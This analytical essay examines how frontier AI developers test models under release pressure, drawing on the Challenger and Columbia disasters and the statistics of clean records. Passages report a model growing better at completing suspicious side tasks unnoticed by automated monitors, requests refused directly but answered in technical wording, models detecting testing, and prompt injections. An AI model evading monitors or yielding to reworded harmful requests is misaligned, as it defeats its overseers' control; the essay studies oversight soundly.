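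Testers also have to search harder for a model's full ability. On one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as with the standard one. A tester who used only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated the model. Trying several scaffolds takes more runs, and testers may have to repeat the search for each new model because the best scaffold can change.

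Testing a model takes more running time when the tasks are longer. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. That takes 500 hours of running time if each run lasts ten minutes, and 30,000 hours if each lasts ten hours. The tester can do many runs at once, but only with enough computing power and a developer that allows that many queries. Testers of the most capable models need the long runs because some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only when a model works alone for hours.

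### Automated testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded to faster releases by automating more of their testing. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning had let OpenAI improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so the company wanted automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence".

Under the OpenAI framework, every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations". These are automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results. If the scores are low enough, the group can decide that no more testing is needed. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve human experts attacking the model, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

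This is a sensible way to use scarce experts. Once an automated test exists, running it on 16 models a year takes little more staff time than running it on four. But the test measures only a proxy for risk. A model's score on virology questions, for example, matters only if it tracks how much the model would help someone in a laboratory. OpenAI uses its deep dives partly to check such links. If it did one every six months, each would have to cover two releases at a pace of four a year, and eight at a pace of 16. The proxy might stop working before the eighth release without anyone having checked it.

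Automated testing can find problems that people would probably miss. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had 20 AI agents look for misbehaviour in parallel, collected their findings, and asked a model to propose 20 new lines of investigation. It repeated this about 50 times, for a total of roughly 1,000 investigations. The agents found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make illegal drugs but sometimes answered the same requests in more technical wording.

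People still have to interpret the results of automated tests. Anthropic earlier tested its auditing methods on models it had deliberately made to misbehave. The scores alone did not distinguish some dangerous models from merely erratic ones, so staff had to read the transcripts. More automated tests produce more transcripts, and unless the company adds readers, people will check a smaller share of them.

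In a more serious case, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to debug the software used to test it. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. However, the same system card reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Anthropic could have a different model do the debugging, or have a person who understands the code check every change. Human review would be safer but would use up much of the time the model had saved.

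### Releases that count as small changes

A company can also save time by treating a new model as an incremental release, a small change to one it has already tested. This can go wrong even if each change really is small.

Suppose a company runs a full round of tests only when a model is at least 25 percent more capable than the one before it, and each new model is 15 percent more capable than the last. After eight releases, capability has risen to 1.15⁸, or 3.06 times its original level, and the company has never run the full tests. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have faced the same problem with products that change step by step.

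The fault lies in comparing each model with the one released just before it. If the company instead compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, the second release would be 32 percent more capable, and every second model would get the full tests, or four of the eight releases. No one can measure AI capability on a single scale like this, and real progress is uneven, but the choice of baseline matters for any rule that exempts small changes.

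The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. A small improvement that Anthropic does not analyse leaves this baseline unchanged, so small improvements add up until one of them triggers the requirement. The policy may still leave a gap, because Anthropic can also publish an analysis when it does not have to, and a brief one for each small improvement would keep raising the baseline. Anthropic would then have analysed every model, but perhaps none of them in depth.

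The OpenAI framework covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risks. This criterion depends on the model's absolute capability, so in principle it should still cover a model that improves through a series of small gains. But the framework includes incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Someone has to judge whether a gain is significant before the company decides how much to test, and a series of modest, expected gains gives staff little reason to examine the model more closely. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

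OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). In the same week, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". Releasing GPT-4.1 without a report was consistent with that promise only because OpenAI itself decided which models were frontier models.

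Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse for not publishing evaluations of powerful models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The framework allows exceptions if OpenAI has reason to believe that a fine-tuned model has become much more capable. OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1, so outsiders could not tell whether it had skipped the safety tests.

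A company can decide that a release does not advance its capability frontier and still test it at length. Anthropic reached that decision about Opus 4.8 in May 2026, because the model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already analysed. It still tested Opus 4.8 for biological, hacking and alignment risks, brought in the UK institute, and ran a one-week public contest to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document to hijack a model. The system card is more than 240 pages long.

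There is a good case for testing minor models less. If a company has already tested a more capable model, a weaker one that reaches the same users with the same safeguards should not let them do much harm that they could not already do. The time saved could go to the models that matter most. In the example of 16 releases a year, the team has 5,600 hours for testing after setup. If 12 of the models are minor and get 50 hours each, the other four can have 1,250 hours each, instead of the 350 they would get from an even split.

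This argument applies to what a model can do, and much less to how it tends to behave or who will use it. Opus 4.8 was somewhat easier to hijack with prompt injections than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's added safeguards closed the gap in practice. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, which also did not advance the company's frontier, posed a very low alignment risk, but a higher one than earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, while anyone could use Opus 4.8, so the company had to consider whether Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments.

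## Why do launches without incident weaken oversight?

A company that frequently releases models soon has a long run of launches without a disaster. Its managers may conclude that their checks were stricter than necessary and relax them. NASA's managers reasoned much the same way about the space shuttle until *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. A presidential commission led by William Rogers then published documents and testimony showing how it happened.

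### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built them in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary ring in case the first failed. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

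In a 1977 test, the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol doubted that the opening would cause significant problems, and the basic design stayed. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work as a backup, so the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but managers signed a waiver about a week before the next launch.

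Meanwhile, gas was burning the rings in flight.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not discuss it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | Accepted it, because Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing |
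| January 1985 | Soot behind several primary rings, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Accepted it as "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inches, and erosion of the secondary ring behind it | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for the next six flights |

The O-ring damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. He also waived it, and the senior managers above Marshall never learned that it existed. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked a Thiokol engineer why, he answered, "Because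 I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then marked the problem closed by mistake, five days before *Challenger*'s last launch.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked the logic of accepting the damage. On one flight, a ring had eroded a third as deep as it would have to for it to fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

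### Fewer safety staff for more flights

NASA completed the shuttle's test flights in July 1982 and declared the system operational. Safety staffing at Marshall and at headquarters then fell while the number of flights rose, according to the Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program*. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. A panel on crew safety had already lapsed. In 1983, NASA also stopped requiring Marshall to report most booster problems to the shuttle's programme managers in Houston.

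The commission thought NASA had apparently cut staff because it believed routine flights needed less safety work. The commission was inferring a motive, and tight budgets and hiring freezes also reduced the shuttle workforce in these years. But NASA did treat the shuttle as a finished product while engineers were still learning how it behaved.

NASA's launch schedule made this problem worse. The Rogers Commission's *Pressures on the System* describes how the nine flights of 1985 already strained the agency's staff and equipment, while it planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Managers held the readiness review for *Challenger*'s last flight while the previous mission was still in orbit, and inspectors found O-ring erosion from that mission four days after the review. A faster schedule can therefore make a record look cleaner than it is, because managers approve the next launch before they know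 what went wrong on the last one.

### The burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a freezing night at the launch site. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* describes the teleconference that followed. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation, and Mulloy rejected the reasoning. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. During the break, a senior executive at the company told Robert Lund, its vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation.

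Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its boosters were ready. He said of the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not, because they had little data on cold rings and most rings had sealed. Neither side had enough evidence to prove its case, so the decision depended on which side had the burden of proof. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference. *Challenger* launched the next morning with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

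A better reading of the flight record would have helped the engineers. The managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. The pattern became obvious when the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The undamaged flights had all launched at 66°F or above, so they were evidence only about warm launches.

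### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term normalization of deviance for the process by which a departure from a safety norm comes to count as normal because no disaster followed. In her account, the same sequence kept recurring at NASA. Engineers found a sign of danger, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had accepted, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. An AI company can make the same mistake if it compares each model only with the previous one.

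*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) describes how engineers kept trying to fix the shuttle's booster joints, and how their repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. One safety measure probably made the damage worse. From early 1984, technicians checked the main booster joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which could blow holes in the protective putty and give hot gas a path to the O-rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in those joints, but more than half did after the change.

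Vaughan contrasted her explanation with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety rule because they decide the benefits are worth it. Many news stories explained the *Challenger* disaster that way. She told Times Higher Education that the actions she had taken for violations turned out to be "completely consistent with NASA rules". The two explanations call for different remedies, because penalties may deter a manager who knowingly breaks a rule but do little about one who sincerely believes he is following it.

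The documents mostly support Vaughan. Engineers measured and recorded the damage, and managers signed waivers under procedures that allowed them. But NASA also required project offices to report launch constraints to programme managers, and Marshall did not. Feynman left open whether senior managers believed their own claims about reliability or exaggerated them to protect NASA's funding. Normalization explains the gradual acceptance of erosion better than it explains Marshall's failure to report or any exaggeration by senior managers.

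### Columbia

After *Challenger*, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights that all landed safely, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

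The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA repeated much of the pattern of 1986 when it missed the warning from the foam. Managers were again under pressure to meet a launch schedule, and engineers who wanted pictures of the damaged wing again had to show that the shuttle was unsafe. The board traced the accident partly to practices "rooted in the Space Shuttle Program's history and culture", as quoted in *NASA Cultures*. Todd La Porte, who contributed to the book, calls organisational culture a "slippery concept", and it is hard to test whether a culture caused an accident. It is easier to establish that NASA repeatedly accepted foam strikes, even though it had reorganised its safety staff and every manager knew about *Challenger*.

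### What a clean record proves

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 successes before it could not support the managers' figure.

Suppose that every launch has the same probability p of failure and that the launches are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one for which such a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

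(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 24 flights without a loss, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 12 percent, or one loss in every eight or nine flights. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would have taken 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

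The record also did little to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 successes was 79 percent if the engineers were right and almost 100 percent if the managers were. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right before the first flight should therefore have ended up only about 56 percent confident in the managers' figure.

Frontier AI has a short record by the same standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made at least 55 frontier releases between the start of 2023 and late November 2026. Even if all 55 had carried the same risk and none had caused a catastrophe, the upper bound on that risk would be about 5 percent per release. A company would need about 3,000 releases without incident to show from its record alone that it meets the 1-in-1,000 limit in the earlier example of a $1 billion failure.

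The releases also did not all carry the same risk. When systems differ, a clean record puts an upper bound only on the average failure rate of past systems. Suppose each system is 10 percent more likely to fail than the one before. After 24 successes, the upper bound on the 25th system's chance of failure is about 30 percent, compared with 12 percent if all the systems were equally likely to fail. If the risk could jump by any amount between releases, the record would put no upper bound on the next system's risk.

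Some failures were impossible for earlier systems. A model that cannot find unknown software flaws will never use one to attack a power grid, however little its developer tests it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it had no earlier launches of models with comparable hacking ability to draw on. Similarly, *Challenger*'s managers had 24 successful shuttle flights, but none at temperatures below 53°F.

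The shuttle's record also contained signs of trouble. Feynman pointed out that when the true risk is fairly high, trouble and near failures usually appear before a disaster. By the commission's count, seven of the 24 flights had O-ring damage. Managers who counted only lost shuttles as failures had 24 successes, but that count left out the damaged seals on more than a quarter of flights.

### Why people count near misses as successes

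NASA had both past successes and schedule pressure, so the shuttle case doesn't show the effect of each one separately. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied past success by itself in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or developed a flaw and survived by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the ordinary success, and lower after the failure.

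In another experiment, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a storm might disable it. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more likely to drive on, although the researchers gave everyone the same odds for the next storm. They had no reason to revise those odds, but the risk seemed to feel smaller to them. The simulation is a poor substitute for a launch review with expert staff and formal rules, but the experiments show that people can take more risks after a lucky escape even when no customer or manager is hurrying them.

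The security company CrowdStrike described similar reasoning in its review of a failed software update. On 19 July 2024, it sent new threat-detection data to customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike had tested this type of data in March and then released four sets of it without trouble. It listed those releases among its reasons for shipping the July update, along with the March tests and its trust in an automated checker. The checker had a bug and passed the faulty data.

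Four successes are weak evidence even for identical updates, since the exact upper bound on the failure rate is still 53 percent. The July update also differed from the earlier ones because its data used a 21st input field. The software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values, but the earlier releases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read the missing value. The July update made it try, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike could have released many more updates of the earlier kind without discovering the fault.

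### Is it happening in AI?

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are drifting from safe practice, as NASA did. They draw on the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and earlier research to identify four mechanisms: pressure to deliver, false assurance from past success, organisational structures that keep safety information from decision-makers, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are now present at frontier AI companies.

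The evidence is strongest on oversight. Public documents confirm that developers largely police themselves. Several safety researchers have left these companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety.

The argument that uneventful launches create false assurance rests mostly on an analogy. The paper argues that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to justify for the next. That is plausible, but the paper documents no meeting, memo or policy change in which an AI company cut a test because earlier launches had gone well. The paper also claims that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution, as Lund told the commission it had at NASA. Three of the four works cited for this claim were published between 2014 and 2018, before any of today's frontier models existed, so they can explain why competition might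 shift the burden but not show that it has shifted at a particular company.

The choice of cases is another weakness, because all three ended in disaster. Suppose 100 organisations run dangerous technologies, 60 of them gradually relax their standards, and three of those 60 have a disaster. A researcher who studies only those three disasters will find relaxed standards every time, but will miss the other 57 organisations that relaxed theirs without a disaster. To find out how much relaxing standards raises the risk, the researcher would also have to study those 57 and the 40 that did not relax their standards. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how normalization works, "not how often" it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The process therefore looks widespread,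 but the review covered research that had already applied the concept, so it can't be used to estimate how many organisations avoid it.

Feynman found no gradual lowering of standards among the people at NASA who checked the shuttle's flight software. An independent team tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found at that stage as very serious. It had found only about six in all the years of programming. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because the shuttle had flown for so long, and Feynman urged NASA to refuse. The software group worked for the same agency and on the same schedule as the booster managers, and had seen the same run of successful flights. Its example suggests that past success tempts people to test less, but that an independent team with a strict standard can resist.

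Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", since the same changes in policy might come from companies learning what works. They propose checking what prompts the changes, which should be new safety information if companies are learning and competitive events if they are normalizing risk.

The evidence so far is mixed. Four leading developers have weakened their pause commitments, as one would expect from normalization. But after safety incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk and OpenAI added alignment tests for internal use. Both companies became more cautious in response, whereas NASA's managers had mostly responded to warnings by accepting more damage. However, these are only a few public decisions, and outsiders rarely see the meetings where a company decides that a test is no longer necessary.

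Normalization is also harder to recognise in AI. The shuttle's designers had specified that hot gas should not reach the O-rings, so any erosion was plainly a deviation. AI developers have few such settled standards. If a new model detects in 40 percent of samples that it is being tested, no design document specifies whether that rate is acceptable, so the previous model's rate easily becomes the standard.

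### When a good record should count

Experience can still be useful evidence. Feynman himself used it to estimate the reliability of the shuttle's main engines, which had run for about 250,000 seconds in total with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen of those came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, which suggested that the engineers' repairs were working. Feynman still allowed for at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk from unknown faults at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

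A clean record is evidence of safety when the system and its use stay the same. A developer that has run one model for a year with the same safeguards and similar customers knows more about its risks than it did at launch, and can reasonably spend less time repeating tests for problems that would have shown up by then.

How reliable the record is also depends on how much the model will be used in the future. A year without a serious incident is good evidence about the following week, but much weaker evidence about the following year. If a model has handled a billion requests without a serious incident, the upper bound on its failure rate is three per billion requests. At that rate, the chance of a serious incident over another ten million requests is at most about 3 percent, but another billion requests could bring an average of up to three incidents.

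People can also start using an AI model differently while the model stays the same. Once attackers share a jailbreak like the one the UK institute found for GPT-5.5, a million earlier conversations with ordinary customers are weak evidence of what the model will do for attackers.

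## How does commercial dependence change the cost of delay?

Even managers who think a model needs another week of testing have to weigh that week against the cost of launching later. Delay costs a company little when it has few customers and no close rivals, but much more once customers want the next model, competitors are about to release theirs, and the company owes large payments that only growing revenue can cover.

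### A model of the decision

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A company tests a new AI model for t days before release. Each day costs the company c in lost or postponed business. Without testing, the release would cause a serious failure with probability p₀. Testing lowers that probability at a steady rate k, to p₀e^(−kt) after t days. A failure would cost the company L, so its total expected cost is

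c·t + L·p₀·e^(−kt).

The cost of delay grows by the same amount every day, while each day of testing removes less expected loss than the day before, because less risk is left. The company should stop when another day saves exactly what it costs:

k·L·p₀·e^(−kt) = c.

Solving for t gives the best testing time:

t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p₀·L/c).

Suppose k is 0.05, so that each day of testing removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk. Suppose also that p₀ is 0.1, L is $10 billion and c is $1 million. At the start, a day of testing saves about $50 million in expected losses and costs $1 million. The remaining risk halves about every 14 days. After about 78 days, another day of testing would save no more than the $1 million it costs, so the company launches.

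Now suppose the company has grown and its models have become more powerful. A failure would cost it three times as much, but a day of delay costs 20 times as much. Its best testing time falls to 40 days, so the company tests for about half as long as before and accepts nearly seven times the chance of failure, even though nobody has become careless.

The company also bears only part of the harm. If a failure would cost society $300 billion, of which the company would bear $30 billion, 86 days of testing would be best for society.

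| Whose costs count | Cost of a day's delay | Loss from a failure | Best testing time | Chance of failure at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, early on | $1 million | $10 billion | 78 days | 0.2% |
| The company, after growing | $20 million | $30 billion | 40 days | 1.3% |
| Society, after the company has grown | $20 million | $300 billion | 86 days | 0.13% |

Going from 40 days to 86 would cost the company about $920 million and cut society's expected loss from $4 billion to $400 million.

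These results depend mainly on the ratio of L to c. Each doubling of c takes about 14 days off the best testing time, and each doubling of L adds 14. If both had grown twentyfold, the company would still test for 78 days. Commercial success therefore shortens testing only if the cost of delay grows faster than the company's own loss from a failure. That is far from certain, because a more valuable company also has more to lose.

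The figure for society assumes that delay costs society as much as it costs the company. The cost to society could be lower, because society loses little when a sale goes to a rival. It could be higher, because customers may gain more from a model than they pay for it. For 40 days to be the best choice for both, delay would have to cost society $200 million a day, ten times what it costs the company.

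Faster testing can also shorten the test period. If automation doubled k to 0.10, the larger company would test for 27 days instead of 40, but the chance of failure at launch would still fall by half. A shorter test period therefore doesn't prove that a launch is riskier. However, assuming that k stays constant is optimistic, because the same tests eventually stop finding new flaws.

### What a day of delay costs

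Anthropic's IPO filing has made some of the real figures public. Its revenue grew twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue therefore averaged about $13 million a day in 2025 and $183 million a day in that quarter.

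Delaying a new model does not stop sales of the old ones, so the cost of delay is much smaller than total revenue. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, each day of delay would have postponed about $1.3 million of revenue in 2025 and $18 million in the third quarter of 2026. This measure is rough because it counts revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11 percent in that quarter. But by this measure, the cost of delay grew about fourteenfold in little more than a year.

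Revenue also seems to depend on how a company's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period of weaker model quality, when users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions data retention problems and claims of a seasonal dip, so the effect of model quality alone is uncertain.

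Fixed payments add to the pressure. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes how Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, but customers can cut their use fairly quickly. Missing some payments could trigger defaults on other agreements and endanger the company's access to computing power.

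Anthropic was nevertheless in no immediate danger. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, more than 140 times the cost of the 46 extra days in the illustration. A company with that much money can afford to wait, but it risks slower growth and losing ground to its rivals.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. Its success depends largely on having the best models, and it concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as Mills reports. Such warnings are weak evidence about any particular launch, because companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

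Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, 2026). Theft would hurt Anthropic directly, since the thief would have a copy of its main product, so a delay that protected only outsiders would be stronger evidence that the company puts safety before growth.

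### Racing a rival

Competition raises the cost of delay because customers who leave for a rival may not come back. But if two companies each cut a month of testing to get ahead of the other, neither gets ahead and both release riskier models.

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a deadline cutting the time for safety tests at an AI company. OpenAI released the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the May date and that some safety staff felt pressed to rush the tests for catastrophic risks, which they did in about a week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's unnamed sources said. A member of the team that ran the tests said the team had completed them, but that this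 was not the best way to work. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

That week covered only OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks. In the model's system card, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June. Some of this testing therefore took place after the launch, though it may have involved voice features that OpenAI released later.

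The *Post*'s account supports the claim that a company can let its launch date limit how long staff test, when it should wait for the test results before setting a date. Once the company has fixed a date and planned the party, a tester who asks for more time is asking it to cancel those plans. The evidence that Google's conference caused the rush is only circumstantial.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since added provisions about their rivals to their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework states that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the risks have really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

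Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI prevents less harm by holding back its own model if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected one. The argument is weaker if the two models differ in ability, or if a second unprotected model makes it harder for governments to contain the first. A company that promises only to stay somewhat safer than its laxest rival can also lower its standards every time that rival does.

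Anthropic promised in 2023 to delay AI development that might be dangerous. In February 2026, it said it would no longer do so if it believed it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Purnell, *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals*). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

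Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy. Anthropic also plans at least to match its rivals' safety measures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that this promise exempts cases where the company tries hard and fails, and that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a model can be released.

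The promise to delay is weakest in a close race, when it would matter most because each company has the strongest reason to cut its testing. If three companies are roughly level, none has a significant lead, so the promise would bind none of them even if all three had made it.

GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, takes a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it would not keep, and its overall verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. This is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, but even an awkward public promise is useful because a company has to explain itself when it breaks one.

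### Evaluators who need permission

Outside evaluators could counter these pressures, but most can't work without the developer's consent. An evaluator that works with three developers and angers one may lose a third of its access. Developers can shut out even a government body. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Fable 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing.

Developers also review much of what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR had an informal understanding that they would check it only for confidential information. METR defends the arrangement by arguing that developers should be able to share technical details without those details spreading further, and that both sides can try new methods more easily without formal oversight. But an informal understanding protects the evaluator only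 as long as the company chooses to respect it.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced an embedded programme that gives outsiders a closer view on similar terms. Four organisations agreed to work with the company, some of them inside its offices. The table draws on Mowshowitz's description of the programme, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

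| Assessor | What it will examine | Duration | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and error | Not stated | Covers one selected run |
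| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI declined and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee matters most for internal models, since the public will not see those results. The public has good reason to ask about these models because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

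In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' remits were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and outsiders can hardly find those from documents that the company has selected.

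OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo had said OpenAI limited its access, and Nightingale's researchers thought the group might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

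Goodfire raises a different concern, because an assessor that a developer might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, which suggests that it values its independence.

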